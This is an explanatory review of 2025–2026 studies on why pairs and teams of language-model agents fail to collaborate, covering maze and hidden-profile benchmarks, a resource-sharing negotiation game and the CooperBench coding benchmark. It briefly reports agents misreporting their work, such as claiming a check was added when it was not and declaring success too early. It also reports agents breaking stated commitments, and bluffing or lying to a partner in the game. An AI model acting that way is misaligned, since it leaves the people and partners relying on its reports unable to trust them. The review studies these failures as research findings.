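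In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which mean the same squares in either order, so agreeing on both did not expose the mistake. The two people with different vast meadows on their maps had the same problem.

### What pairs lose

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this design to 32 tasks and 11 models. They define the tax as

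tax = s(solo) − s(pair)

where s(solo) is a model's average score, from 0 to 1, when it has the whole problem, and s(pair) is the average score of two copies with half each. They ran each combination 50 times.

| Tasks | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
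| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

One agent given both halves of the problem did nearly as well as one given the whole problem, so merging the halves accounts for only 14 to 20 percent of the tax. The rest appeared when two agents had to work together. Messages could be any length, so each agent could have copied out its half for the other. On the spatial and relational tasks, agents often did something like this, and many pairs still failed.

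In theory the tax can't be negative, because a single agent that made the best use of the whole problem could do anything a pair could. Real models fall short of that ideal, and on the constraint tasks pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro each beat a single copy of the same model.

Sun and colleagues meant the tasks to be easy for one agent, but GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.575 when working alone. For weaker models, the tax therefore reflects both the difficulty of collaborating and the difficulty of the puzzles.

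### Where the conversations go wrong

Sun and colleagues had a language model check each conversation for four steps:

| Step | What the agents should do | A conversation that failed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Make only claims that they can trace to one agent's information | Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls on its own street map with rows and columns swapped, and its partner never challenged the list |
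| Question | Ask the partner for a specific fact | Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues, never asked for one, and got 1 answer in 12 right |
| Combined picture | Set out the facts from both halves before deciding | Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move through a maze and then stopped |
| Recomputation | Have the receiver work through a proposed answer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall on it, proposed a route through the wall, and ended the task in the same message |

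Sun and colleagues call the first step "grounding", but they mean only that a claim has a source. A partner can still misunderstand a well-sourced claim. The fourth step is closer to Clark's idea of evidence of understanding. A partner that retraces the route square by square demonstrates how it understood the route, rather than only acknowledging it with "I agree".

All four steps were more common in successful conversations, and 67 percent of the failures lacked at least two. Agents that skipped building the combined picture usually skipped the recomputation too, which makes sense because they had little to recompute. Another 13 percent of failures included all four steps, so missing steps do not explain every failure. When four experts relabelled 100 conversations, the model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with the experts' majority view.

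Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, did not start with a list of steps. They had pairs of GPT-4o agents hold 400 conversations over four visual tasks, then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,621 errors and grouped similar ones together. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and they tested no other. They sorted the errors into six types:

| Failure | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Not verifying progress, or declaring success too early | 34.7% |
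| Ignoring feedback | 21.2% |
| Vague, wordy or repetitive messages | 17.4% |
| Losing track of what they had tried | 15.1% |
| Poor spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Misreading the screen | 5.6% |

Ignoring feedback was the behavior that best distinguished unsuccessful conversations from successful ones. It occurred in 78.5 percent of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 percent of successful ones. In one case, an agent submitted a sequence of symbols, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again. Part of the difference may be that unsuccessful conversations lasted longer and so gave agents more feedback to ignore. A conversation ended when the pair solved the task and otherwise continued for up to 30 turns.

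Hernandez and Wilson did not test how well one agent does the tasks alone when given all the information. Their results therefore don't show which failures came from the conversation and which GPT-4o would have made alone, such as misreading a grid that both agents could see.

### Telling agents to ask and check

If skipping the four steps causes failures, telling agents to take them should help. Sun and colleagues told agents to cite a source for every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's answer before finishing. They also left out each instruction in turn.

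| Instructions | Share of the tax recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 38% | 24 to 52% |
| All but the source | 28% | 13 to 43% |
| All but the question | 18% | 5 to 32% |
| All but the combined picture | 36% | 23 to 50% |
| All but the recomputation | 10% | −4 to 23% |

Recomputation seems to matter most, since without that instruction the benefit was small and could have been zero. Leaving out the combined picture made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues argue that each family of tasks depends on a different step, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. For relational tasks, for example, all four instructions together recovered 41 percent of the tax, with an interval from 3 to 79 percent.

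The agents took fewer turns with the instructions, 15.9 on average instead of 18.2, but wrote 43 percent more text, so some of the improvement may come from working through more of the problem in writing. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the main analysis gives an average rise of 0.079 in the pairs' scores, while the comparison of conversation lengths gives a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much.

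Hernandez and Wilson wrote an instruction for each of their six failure types and ran another 200 conversations.

| Task | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a row of tangrams that only one agent can see | 34% | 46% |
| Guide a partner across a map that only one agent can see | 55% | 68% |
| Complete a grid on which one agent places X and the other O | 73% | 80% |
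| Find the differences between two pictures | 80% | 88% |
| All tasks | 60.5% | 70.5% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant (p = .019), but the improvement on each individual task was not, with only 50 new conversations per task. The instructions included never resubmitting a failed answer and changing strategy after two failures. This is also good advice for an agent working alone, so the pairs may have become better at solving puzzles without communicating any better.

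### Facts nobody thinks to mention

Agents in the maze could see that squares were missing, but in many real tasks nobody knows who lacks what information. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a test of this for human groups, called a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted it for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench.

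In one task, four agents choose between North Hill, East Town and West City as a place of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
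- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single fact looks decisive alone, and the agents don't know that the others have different facts.

Discussion helped most models somewhat, but groups still did far worse than single agents that had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for the single agents. Before discussion, the models' scores ranged from 8 to 22 percent.

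People also find it hard to combine what each of them knows. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' scores from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 percent. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8 to 23.3 percent through discussion, compared with 73.3 percent when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed just over half the gap for people and just under a third for GPT-4.1.

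Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them by automatically adding everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The starting scores are surprisingly low given that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent on the full benchmark, so they may exaggerate the improvement. But the final scores leave little doubt that both models could use the facts once they had them.

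Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy on the three tasks to only 46.7 percent, and telling them that their information differed raised it to 36.7 percent. A fixed procedure worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80 percent on the 18 tasks, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 percent. The procedure gave agents a reason to mention something that didn't support the favourite, although it did not tell them that their facts differed.

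### Does a longer exchange beat a single message?

HiddenBench's agents had up to 15 rounds to ask each other questions, but one good message from each might have been enough. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the back-and-forth itself helps.

They first define how much interaction a game needs. Player 1 must give the answer, and no message may be longer than n tokens (short pieces of text). A game has interactivity level k if some strategy gives player 1 an expected score above a chosen threshold after k messages.

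- **Level 0:** Player 1 can answer without help.
- **Level 1:** One message from player 2 is enough, as when player 2 names the object in a picture.
- **Level 2:** Player 1 speaks first. To find out whose picture contains more beads, player 1 asks how many player 2 can see, and player 2 says "three".
- **Level 3:** Player 2 lists some items, player 1 picks out those that both have, and player 2 describes them in detail.

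A game at one level also belongs to every higher level, because players can always send a message they don't need. The level depends on the message length limit, n, because with long enough messages player 2 could answer every possible question in advance. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used pictures, chess boards and databases, which are hard to describe in a few words.

In the main test, each player had 128 tokens. With two turns, each player could send one message of up to 128 tokens, and with 16 turns, eight messages of up to 16 tokens each. More turns should never hurt, because a player could split the long message into eight pieces and ignore the replies. Pairs that use the replies should do better.

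Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game with five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones.

| Game | Effect of allowing more turns |
|---|---|
| Decide which of two chess boards came earlier | Gemini models improved somewhat when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The other three models stayed near chance |
| Answer a question about two pictures, one seen by each player | Little change for most models |
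| Pick the photograph that a partner describes | All models got worse |
| Pick the tangram that a partner describes | All models got worse |
| Find the one person listed in both databases | Models improved substantially |

The improvement in the database game is less impressive than it looks, because the models mostly suggested one person per turn until they found a match. A program that suggested people at random improved in much the same way, and when given 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on.

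In the photograph and tangram games, the main problem was that models answered too soon. The prompts told players to keep talking until they were sure, but when Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 16 turns over a photograph, it used fewer than four on average, so it exchanged less information than in the two-turn game. The results therefore don't show how well these models would do if they used more of their turns.

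Eisenstein and colleagues considered whether the agents were too agreeable. On the chess task, when one Gemini agent suggested an answer before committing to it, its partner accepted correct suggestions far more often than incorrect ones. But some of Hernandez and Wilson's GPT-4o agents gave way even when they were right, so excessive agreement may depend on the model.

People in an earlier study picked the right photograph 86 to 91 percent of the time, more often than any of the models. They used about 60 words per conversation, while the models usually used fewer than 50 tokens per player, so the difference in length may be small. The people also spoke aloud, had five minutes to get through as many photographs as they could, and chose among more pictures, but never had to consider that none might match. They talked in short turns and often said little more than "okay", which fits Clark's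 account.

### What a message has to contain

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) explains when a question is worth a turn. In one of its tasks, one agent has an error code and another has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for every code. If the agent with the manual speaks first, it must send enough information to cover every code, which grows in proportion to the number of entries. If the other agent first sends the code, which takes six bits for a manual with 64 entries, the reply takes only one bit.

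When agents could send 64 tokens in total, two versions of the open model Qwen3.5 answered all 100 cases correctly if they exchanged the code first, but only 74 if they used a fixed rule to send as many of the manual's entries as would fit. When Chu and Shen compressed the whole manual to fit within the limit, a single message worked as well as asking. In Eisenstein and colleagues' terms, the compression turned a level 2 game into a level 1 game.

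Chu and Shen also found that agents can fail to ask, or fail to use a complete answer. Another model, Gemma, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than the fixed rule. With a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received all the information but got only 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer.

Agents can also save space by sending only their conclusions, but this can leave out facts that the other agents need. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly estimates a 50 percent chance that they match, and neither learns anything when they exchange these estimates. In a more detailed version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the facts gave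 it in all 60.

Probabilities do sometimes carry enough. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give a case in which they work and bare recommendations do not. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Each value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the probability that "yes" is the right answer is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the values are 1, −1 and 1. The probability is 0.45, so they should choose "no". Alice doesn't know b₂, so her estimate is 0.70 and she recommends "yes". Bob's estimate is then 0.55, and he also recommends "yes". Alice learns nothing from this, because he would have said "yes" whatever b₂ was. If he had told her "0.55" instead, she could have worked out that b₂ was −1, calculated 0.45 and changed her mind. With recommendations alone, they choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

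This works because Alice's first fact changes her estimate before she hears from Bob, whereas in the connector task neither fact changes an estimate on its own. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that when an agent reports 70 percent, it is right about 70 percent of the time. When Shi and colleagues tried the idea with language models on Davidson and colleagues' mazes, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than proposed moves. Correcting the probabilities for bias improved results for all the models they tested.

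### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

In Davidson and colleagues' maze task, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened a conversation, it typically proposed a coordinate system, stated where the route began and asked for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, it only explained what the symbols meant, and o3 then partly copied its style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved a conversation that two copies of a weaker model then finished, while bringing o3 in later helped less. Since o3 had seen only half the maze, its opening message can't have given them the solution.

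Sun and colleagues paired three strong models with the weak GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 0.352 with a copy of itself.

| Strong model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4.1-nano, strong model first | With GPT-4.1-nano, weak model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

Speaking order made little difference here, and GPT-5 did slightly better when its weak partner spoke first. The benefit of having the strong model speak first may therefore be limited to o3 or to mazes.

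The mixed pairs scored well above the average of the two models' scores, but below the stronger model's score. The size of this loss depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to the stronger model's score when it works alone on the whole problem, which is 0.994 for GPT-5. Their analysis of mixed pairs instead uses its score when paired with a copy of itself, which is 0.932. When GPT-5 spoke first, the loss was 0.288 against the first baseline and 0.226 against the second.

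They also divide each pair's score between its members using the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing out a joint result, and report that every member's share is below its own baseline. But both shares fall below their baselines whenever the two baselines add up to more than the pair's score. In all three pairings the baselines add up to more than 1, the highest possible score, so the shares would have been below them however well the agents collaborated.

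### Do stronger models lose less?

On tasks where the agents know that each has only part of the problem, stronger models' scores mostly fall less when two agents share the work. GPT-5's score fell by only 6 percent when two copies shared Sun and colleagues' tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 8 percent, while the average drop across all 11 models was 28 percent. Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls with capability without exception, but their chart sorts the models by average loss, which guarantees an orderly pattern. Davidson and colleagues found exceptions in Grok-3 and Kimi K2, which both did worse in pairs than the smaller Grok-3-mini.

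Results on HiddenBench are less encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67 percent after discussion, but versions of GPT-5 did not substantially outperform GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when it was given all the facts, the largest gap of any model. The low reasoning setting may explain part of this gap. The tasks also differ in that a hidden square on a map prompts an agent to ask about it, whereas nothing in HiddenBench indicates that a fact is missing. A model may therefore become very good at filling in information it can see is missing without becoming much better at suspecting that other information is missing.

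None of these studies tested the strongest models available by late 2026, but Eisenstein and colleagues added newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found similar trends.

Puzzles make these comparisons possible because researchers know exactly what information each agent has and whether the answer is right. But they leave out some of the main reasons for using several agents, such as doing different parts of a large job at the same time. If one agent can solve a task alone, a pair has little chance of doing better. Most of the puzzles end as soon as the agents give an answer, whereas agents on a longer project have to carry out what they agreed, and some abandon it.

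## Why do AI agents agree on a plan and then fail to carry it out?

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) designed a game in which agents have to act on what they agree on. Two agents discuss how to share some resources, and then each places an order. They do this several times, so they can repair whatever went wrong earlier.

### One supply, two sets of projects

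In each round, the agents share a supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget of 18 and may buy at most two of the three resources. Wood costs 1 per unit, stone 1.5 and gold 3. Each agent also has three private projects that require set amounts of the resources, and it earns a reward every time it completes one. Unspent money is worth nothing.

The agents play four rounds. In each round, they take turns sending up to five messages each, and they write private notes that the other can't see. Then each places its order. If the two orders for any resource add up to more than the supply, which Yao and colleagues call an overdraw, the game cancels the round and neither agent earns anything. Each agent then learns what the other ordered.

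In an invented example, agent A can build a bridge from 3 stone for a reward of 6, agent B can build a wall from 4 stone for a reward of 9, and nothing else is worth building. If either agent had the whole supply to itself, it would earn 18, A by ordering 9 stone for three bridges or B by ordering 8 stone for two walls.

| What the agents do | Stone ordered (supply is 10) | A earns | B earns | Total |
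|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each orders what it would like best | 9 + 8 = 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They split the stone equally | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| They agree on 6 and 4, and keep to it | 6 + 4 = 10 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| They agree on 6 and 4, but A orders 9 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An equal split leaves A with two stones it can't use and B with one, although the split looks fair. The agents can find the better plan only if they learn how much stone each project needs.

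To measure how far the agents' goals conflict, Yao and colleagues divide the highest total the pair could earn, M, by the sum of what each could earn with the supply to itself:

compatibility = M / (V₁ + V₂)

In the example, this ratio is 21 / (18 + 18), or about 0.58. The real games had ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0, both agents can earn their maximum at once. They still need to talk, because each may have several equally good plans and some combinations of plans overdraw. The game is at least level 3 on Eisenstein and colleagues' scale of interactivity.

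The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in all six pairings. Each pairing played 120 games, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. In half of the games, one agent lost its memory after each round, as if a new partner had taken its place. In half, both agents got new projects every round.

| Pair | Overdrawn rounds, ratio 0.5 | Overdrawn rounds, ratio 1.0 | Best joint result, ratio 0.5 | Best joint result, ratio 1.0 |
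|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 22.7% | 3.8% | 38.4% | 86.9% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 6.3% | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 16.3% | 32.5% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 1.3% | 34.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 6.3% | 31.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 7.5% | 21.9% | 52.5% |

Overall, the agents overdrew in 15.7 percent of rounds and reached the best joint result in about half. When goals conflicted most, mixed pairs overdrew less than either model did with a copy of itself, though the difference was negligible for Qwen and Sonnet. Yao and colleagues suggest that having different habits helps when goals conflict, which would make sense if two copies of a model tend to try to take the same resource.

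### What the three comparisons rule out

To rule out poor arithmetic as the cause, Yao and colleagues gave each model all the projects and asked it to find the best allocation alone. They kept only the scenarios that every model solved on its first attempt. Every model could therefore work out the best plan for these scenarios at least once, when it had all the facts and nobody to persuade.

Next, copies of the same model played without messages, though they could still see each other's past orders. In the table, efficiency is the pair's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned.

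| Compatibility | Efficiency without messages | Efficiency with messages | Overdrawn without messages | Overdrawn with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Agents evidently acted on much of what they told each other, or overdraws would not have fallen so far.

In the third comparison, which concerns private information, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played another 120 games in which the instructions listed both agents' projects from the start.

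| Share of rounds, except efficiency and repeats | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal split that fell short of the best result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Repeats of a poor allocation, when the pair could have improved it | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Incompatible beliefs about the game | 37.5% | 1.0% |
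| An agent broke a stated commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

These pairs still missed the best allocation in half the rounds, and they broke commitments about as often as before. If not knowing the partner's projects had been the only obstacle, they should have found the best allocation nearly every time. Yao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is forming a joint plan, committing to it and carrying it out.

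That conclusion is based on one pair of models, and the agents may still have lacked some relevant information. In 12 further games that also revealed each agent's reward function, pairs reached the best joint result in 64.6 percent of rounds.

The biggest change in the table, the fall from 37.5 to 1.0 percent, happened because both agents' projects had the same names, "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c", but the names stood for different things. In one game, an agent said that project_c required two stone, and its partner answered that project_c needed five gold. Each treated the other's statement as a mistake about the rules. The giver and follower with different vast meadows had the same trouble, except that the project agents noticed a mismatch and drew the wrong conclusion from it. This is a real grounding failure, but the researchers could have prevented most such cases by choosing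 different names.

### Four ways to fall short

Yao and colleagues describe four failure modes:

| Failure mode | What they measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing shared history | Drop in best joint results when one agent forgets earlier rounds | 7.7 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash, 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, none for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Stubborn anchoring | Repeating an allocation that avoided an overdraw but could have been better | 29.2% of 339 opportunities |
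| Perfunctory fairness | Equal splits that fell short of the best joint result | 6.1% of rounds |
| Referential binding failure | Ordering something that contradicts an earlier commitment | 41.7% of overdrawn rounds |

Shared history had mixed effects. When their goals were fully compatible, pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents reached the best result in 50 percent of rounds if one agent forgot the history, compared with 38 percent if both remembered it. When both remembered, they repeated a poor allocation on 31 of 51 occasions, compared with 5 of 24 when one forgot.

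Across all models, agents repeated an allocation that had overdrawn only 0.6 percent of the time. But if A and B in the invented example split the stone equally, each earns something and sees no sign that 21 was possible. To find that out, they would have to reopen a question that seems settled.

The evidence against equal splits is weaker. Agents split a resource equally in 12.5 percent of rounds, and 48.8 percent of those rounds fell short. But about 48 percent of all rounds fell short, if overdraws count as falling short, so equal splits may have done little worse than the alternatives. Yao and colleagues think agents split equally to save effort. This resembles Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle, except that each agent saves its own effort to the pair's detriment.

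The fourth mode is the most relevant to why agents abandon a plan. In one transcript, an agent offers to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner, GPT-5 mini, accepts. The first agent then orders 2 stone and all 10 wood, so the pair has ordered 12 wood from a supply of 10 and both earn nothing. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". In its private notes, the agent proposes to "assume they took around 5-8 stone as discussed", although Yao and colleagues report that the notes never refer to the agreement. The agent remembered something about the stone but disregarded its partner's two units of wood.

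In another transcript, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposes to take 6 stone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirms that it will take the other 4. After Sonnet places its order, Qwen says it will take all 10. Qwen writes in its notes that Sonnet can still get the stone it wants, which is impossible.

### Broken promises and self-interest

Yao and colleagues attribute such cases to agents failing to connect each resource and quantity with the earlier promise about it. They acknowledge that their study doesn't fully separate breakdowns in grounding from rational defection, in which an agent understands the agreement but breaks it because it expects to gain.

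An agent that fails to carry out an agreed plan may have lost track of it, or may remember it and break it. On Stalnaker's account, only losing track of the plan removes it from the common ground, so only that is a failure of grounding. Clark's theory explains how two agents come to share a plan, but they need a further reason to keep to it.

The game gave agents some reason to break their agreements. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own reward, and a sample private note, included to show the required format, read, "They might want gold. I should bluff." In one round, an agent noted that its partner had lied to it, told the partner it was "leaning toward fiber", and bought mostly silicon. That looks like retaliation, but it counted as a broken commitment because the labelling rules treated statements such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as commitments. *Why Do Agent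 Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) makes the related point that when agents act for different people, the same act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another.

Self-interest is a poor explanation of the overdraws, however. If B orders 4 stone, as it has just said it will, A gets nothing by ordering 9. A would profit only if B ordered one stone or none. In both transcripts, the agent that broke the agreement was counting on resources its partner had said it would buy. Ordering them anyway would make sense as a threat, but neither agent's notes mention one. A better explanation is that the agent failed to use what its partner said. Self-interest could more easily explain the roughly 300 of the 492 rounds with this label in which an agent broke a commitment without overdrawing.

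Conflicting goals could also explain some of the shortfall in joint results, because the best total may favour one agent, and the other has no reason to accept it unless they take turns. Pairs rarely took turns. The agent with the higher reward changed in only 16.3 percent of consecutive rounds, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in 2.2 percent of cases. Rounds with fully compatible goals are a cleaner measure of coordination, because neither agent had to give anything up. Pairs still missed the best joint result in about 29 percent of those rounds.

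The claim in the paper's abstract that pairs "consistently fail" to reach the best allocations is overstated, since 81.7 percent of games included at least one round with the best joint result. When partners stayed the same throughout, they first reached it after 1.6 rounds on average. But pairs had difficulty reaching it reliably, and one success per game is weak evidence of reliability, because a pair with an even chance in every round would succeed at least once in four rounds 94 percent of the time.

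Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the broken commitments and incompatible beliefs, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled some other categories, including recovery from a misunderstanding. When people labelled 40 of the rounds, Cohen's kappa between them and Gemini was 0.63 for broken commitments and 0.53 for incompatible beliefs. Between them and Opus, it was only 0.30 for recovery. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. Overdraws, orders and rewards come from the game itself, so they don't depend on a model's labels.

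Yao and colleagues also tried two extra instructions in a small set of games where Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had conflicting goals. Telling agents to describe their projects first raised the rate of best joint results from 20.7 to 28.8 percent. Telling them to reason about the partner's goals lowered it to 16.3 percent.

### Two programmers who share a goal

Coding agents working on the same program have no such motive to break an agreement. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program, and each agent sees only the description of its own feature. The features are compatible, but in 77.3 percent of tasks the researchers' own solutions changed overlapping code.

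The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the program. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's copy. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if everything passes. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | Tasks one agent completed | Tasks two agents completed |
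|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, pairs completed 46 percent fewer tasks in total than single agents. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On 46 tasks from three sets, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Those tasks were evidently much easier than average, so only the downward trend is informative.

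### Where to edit and what to build

Agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. For four of the five models, the messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when both agents have changed the same part of a file. But the pairs completed no more tasks. Averaged over the models, they succeeded on 17.1 percent of tasks with messages and 17.6 percent without.

The merging procedure explains part of this. With the standard merging tool alone, messages raised the success rate from 8.6 to 10.7 percent. When that tool failed, Khatua and colleagues tried keeping both agents' changes, then used a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. Software could repair much of the damage that the messages prevented.

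Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing where each agent will edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing what the code should do). Agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. When an agent's first message contained a plan, conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 51.5 percent when it didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers.

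The agents neglected the second. One task concerned a function in the template library Jinja that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in total, mostly about who would edit which lines. The first agent said the function should ignore capitalization by default, but the second later sent a status report that gave the opposite default. The first agent could have replied "No, I meant", as the press officer did when the engineer started pointing out shelters, but it didn't, and the task failed.

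The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. They told each agent that it "must prevent any merge conflicts" and repeatedly asked for file paths and exact line ranges, but said much less about agreeing on names, default values or behaviour. To some extent, then, the agents solved the problem the instructions described. Khatua and colleagues had refined these instructions by studying earlier failures, many of which were overlapping edits.

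### Told, but not taken into account

To find out why coordination broke down, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | What happened | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it weren't | 42% | Both agents announced their changes to the same file, but one wrote its code as though the other's would not exist |
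| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it |
| Communication | The agents failed to exchange what they needed | 26% | One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer |

In roughly three quarters of the 50 cases, an agent had stated its plan and the problem arose afterwards, so more talk of the same kind would probably not have helped. With so few cases, each share could be off by about 13 percentage points either way.

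Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warns another in capital letters not to add a certain section and data type, because the two copies will clash. The other replies that it will add the complete section, including its partner's data type. The reply repeats the substance of the warning, which by Clark and Schaefer's standards is strong evidence that the message got through, but in it the agent also says it will do the opposite. The merged program kept the second agent's version of the data type, which was wrong. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected agents that speak English well to coordinate more closely, but found that their fluency often hid the failures.

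The separate copies make promises harder to rely on. When an agent reports that it has added a check at line 100, its partner can't see the check in its own copy. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that models learn in training to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be deceptive but makes it harder to work with a teammate. This would explain some of the failures of expectation, but not why an agent reports work it hasn't done.

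Some pairs did coordinate well by dividing the work so precisely that nothing was left to interpret. For example, one agent offered two complete alternatives and let the other choose. Both then confirmed the division before starting. Khatua and colleagues found such exchanges mostly in successful attempts, though they were rare even there.

### Failures in larger systems

The agents studied by Yao and colleagues and by Khatua and colleagues worked as equals, but many practical systems give agents fixed roles, such as planner, programmer and tester. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records from seven such systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a failure to correctly track, interpret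 or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions, which largely overlaps with Khatua and colleagues' failures of expectation.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses these categories and attributes 32.3 percent of failures to misalignment between agents, including 6.8 percent where an agent didn't ask for clarification, 1.9 percent where it ignored another's input and 0.8 percent where it withheld information. The paper presents these as rates for its own agents, but its 11.8 percent rate for disobeying the task instructions is identical to the one Cemri and colleagues report, so the breakdown may repeat theirs.

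Either way, ignoring a partner looks much rarer here than in CooperBench, possibly because the settings differ. The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and a central coordinator, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out, so an agent could often see what its partner had done and had less need to remember what the partner had said.

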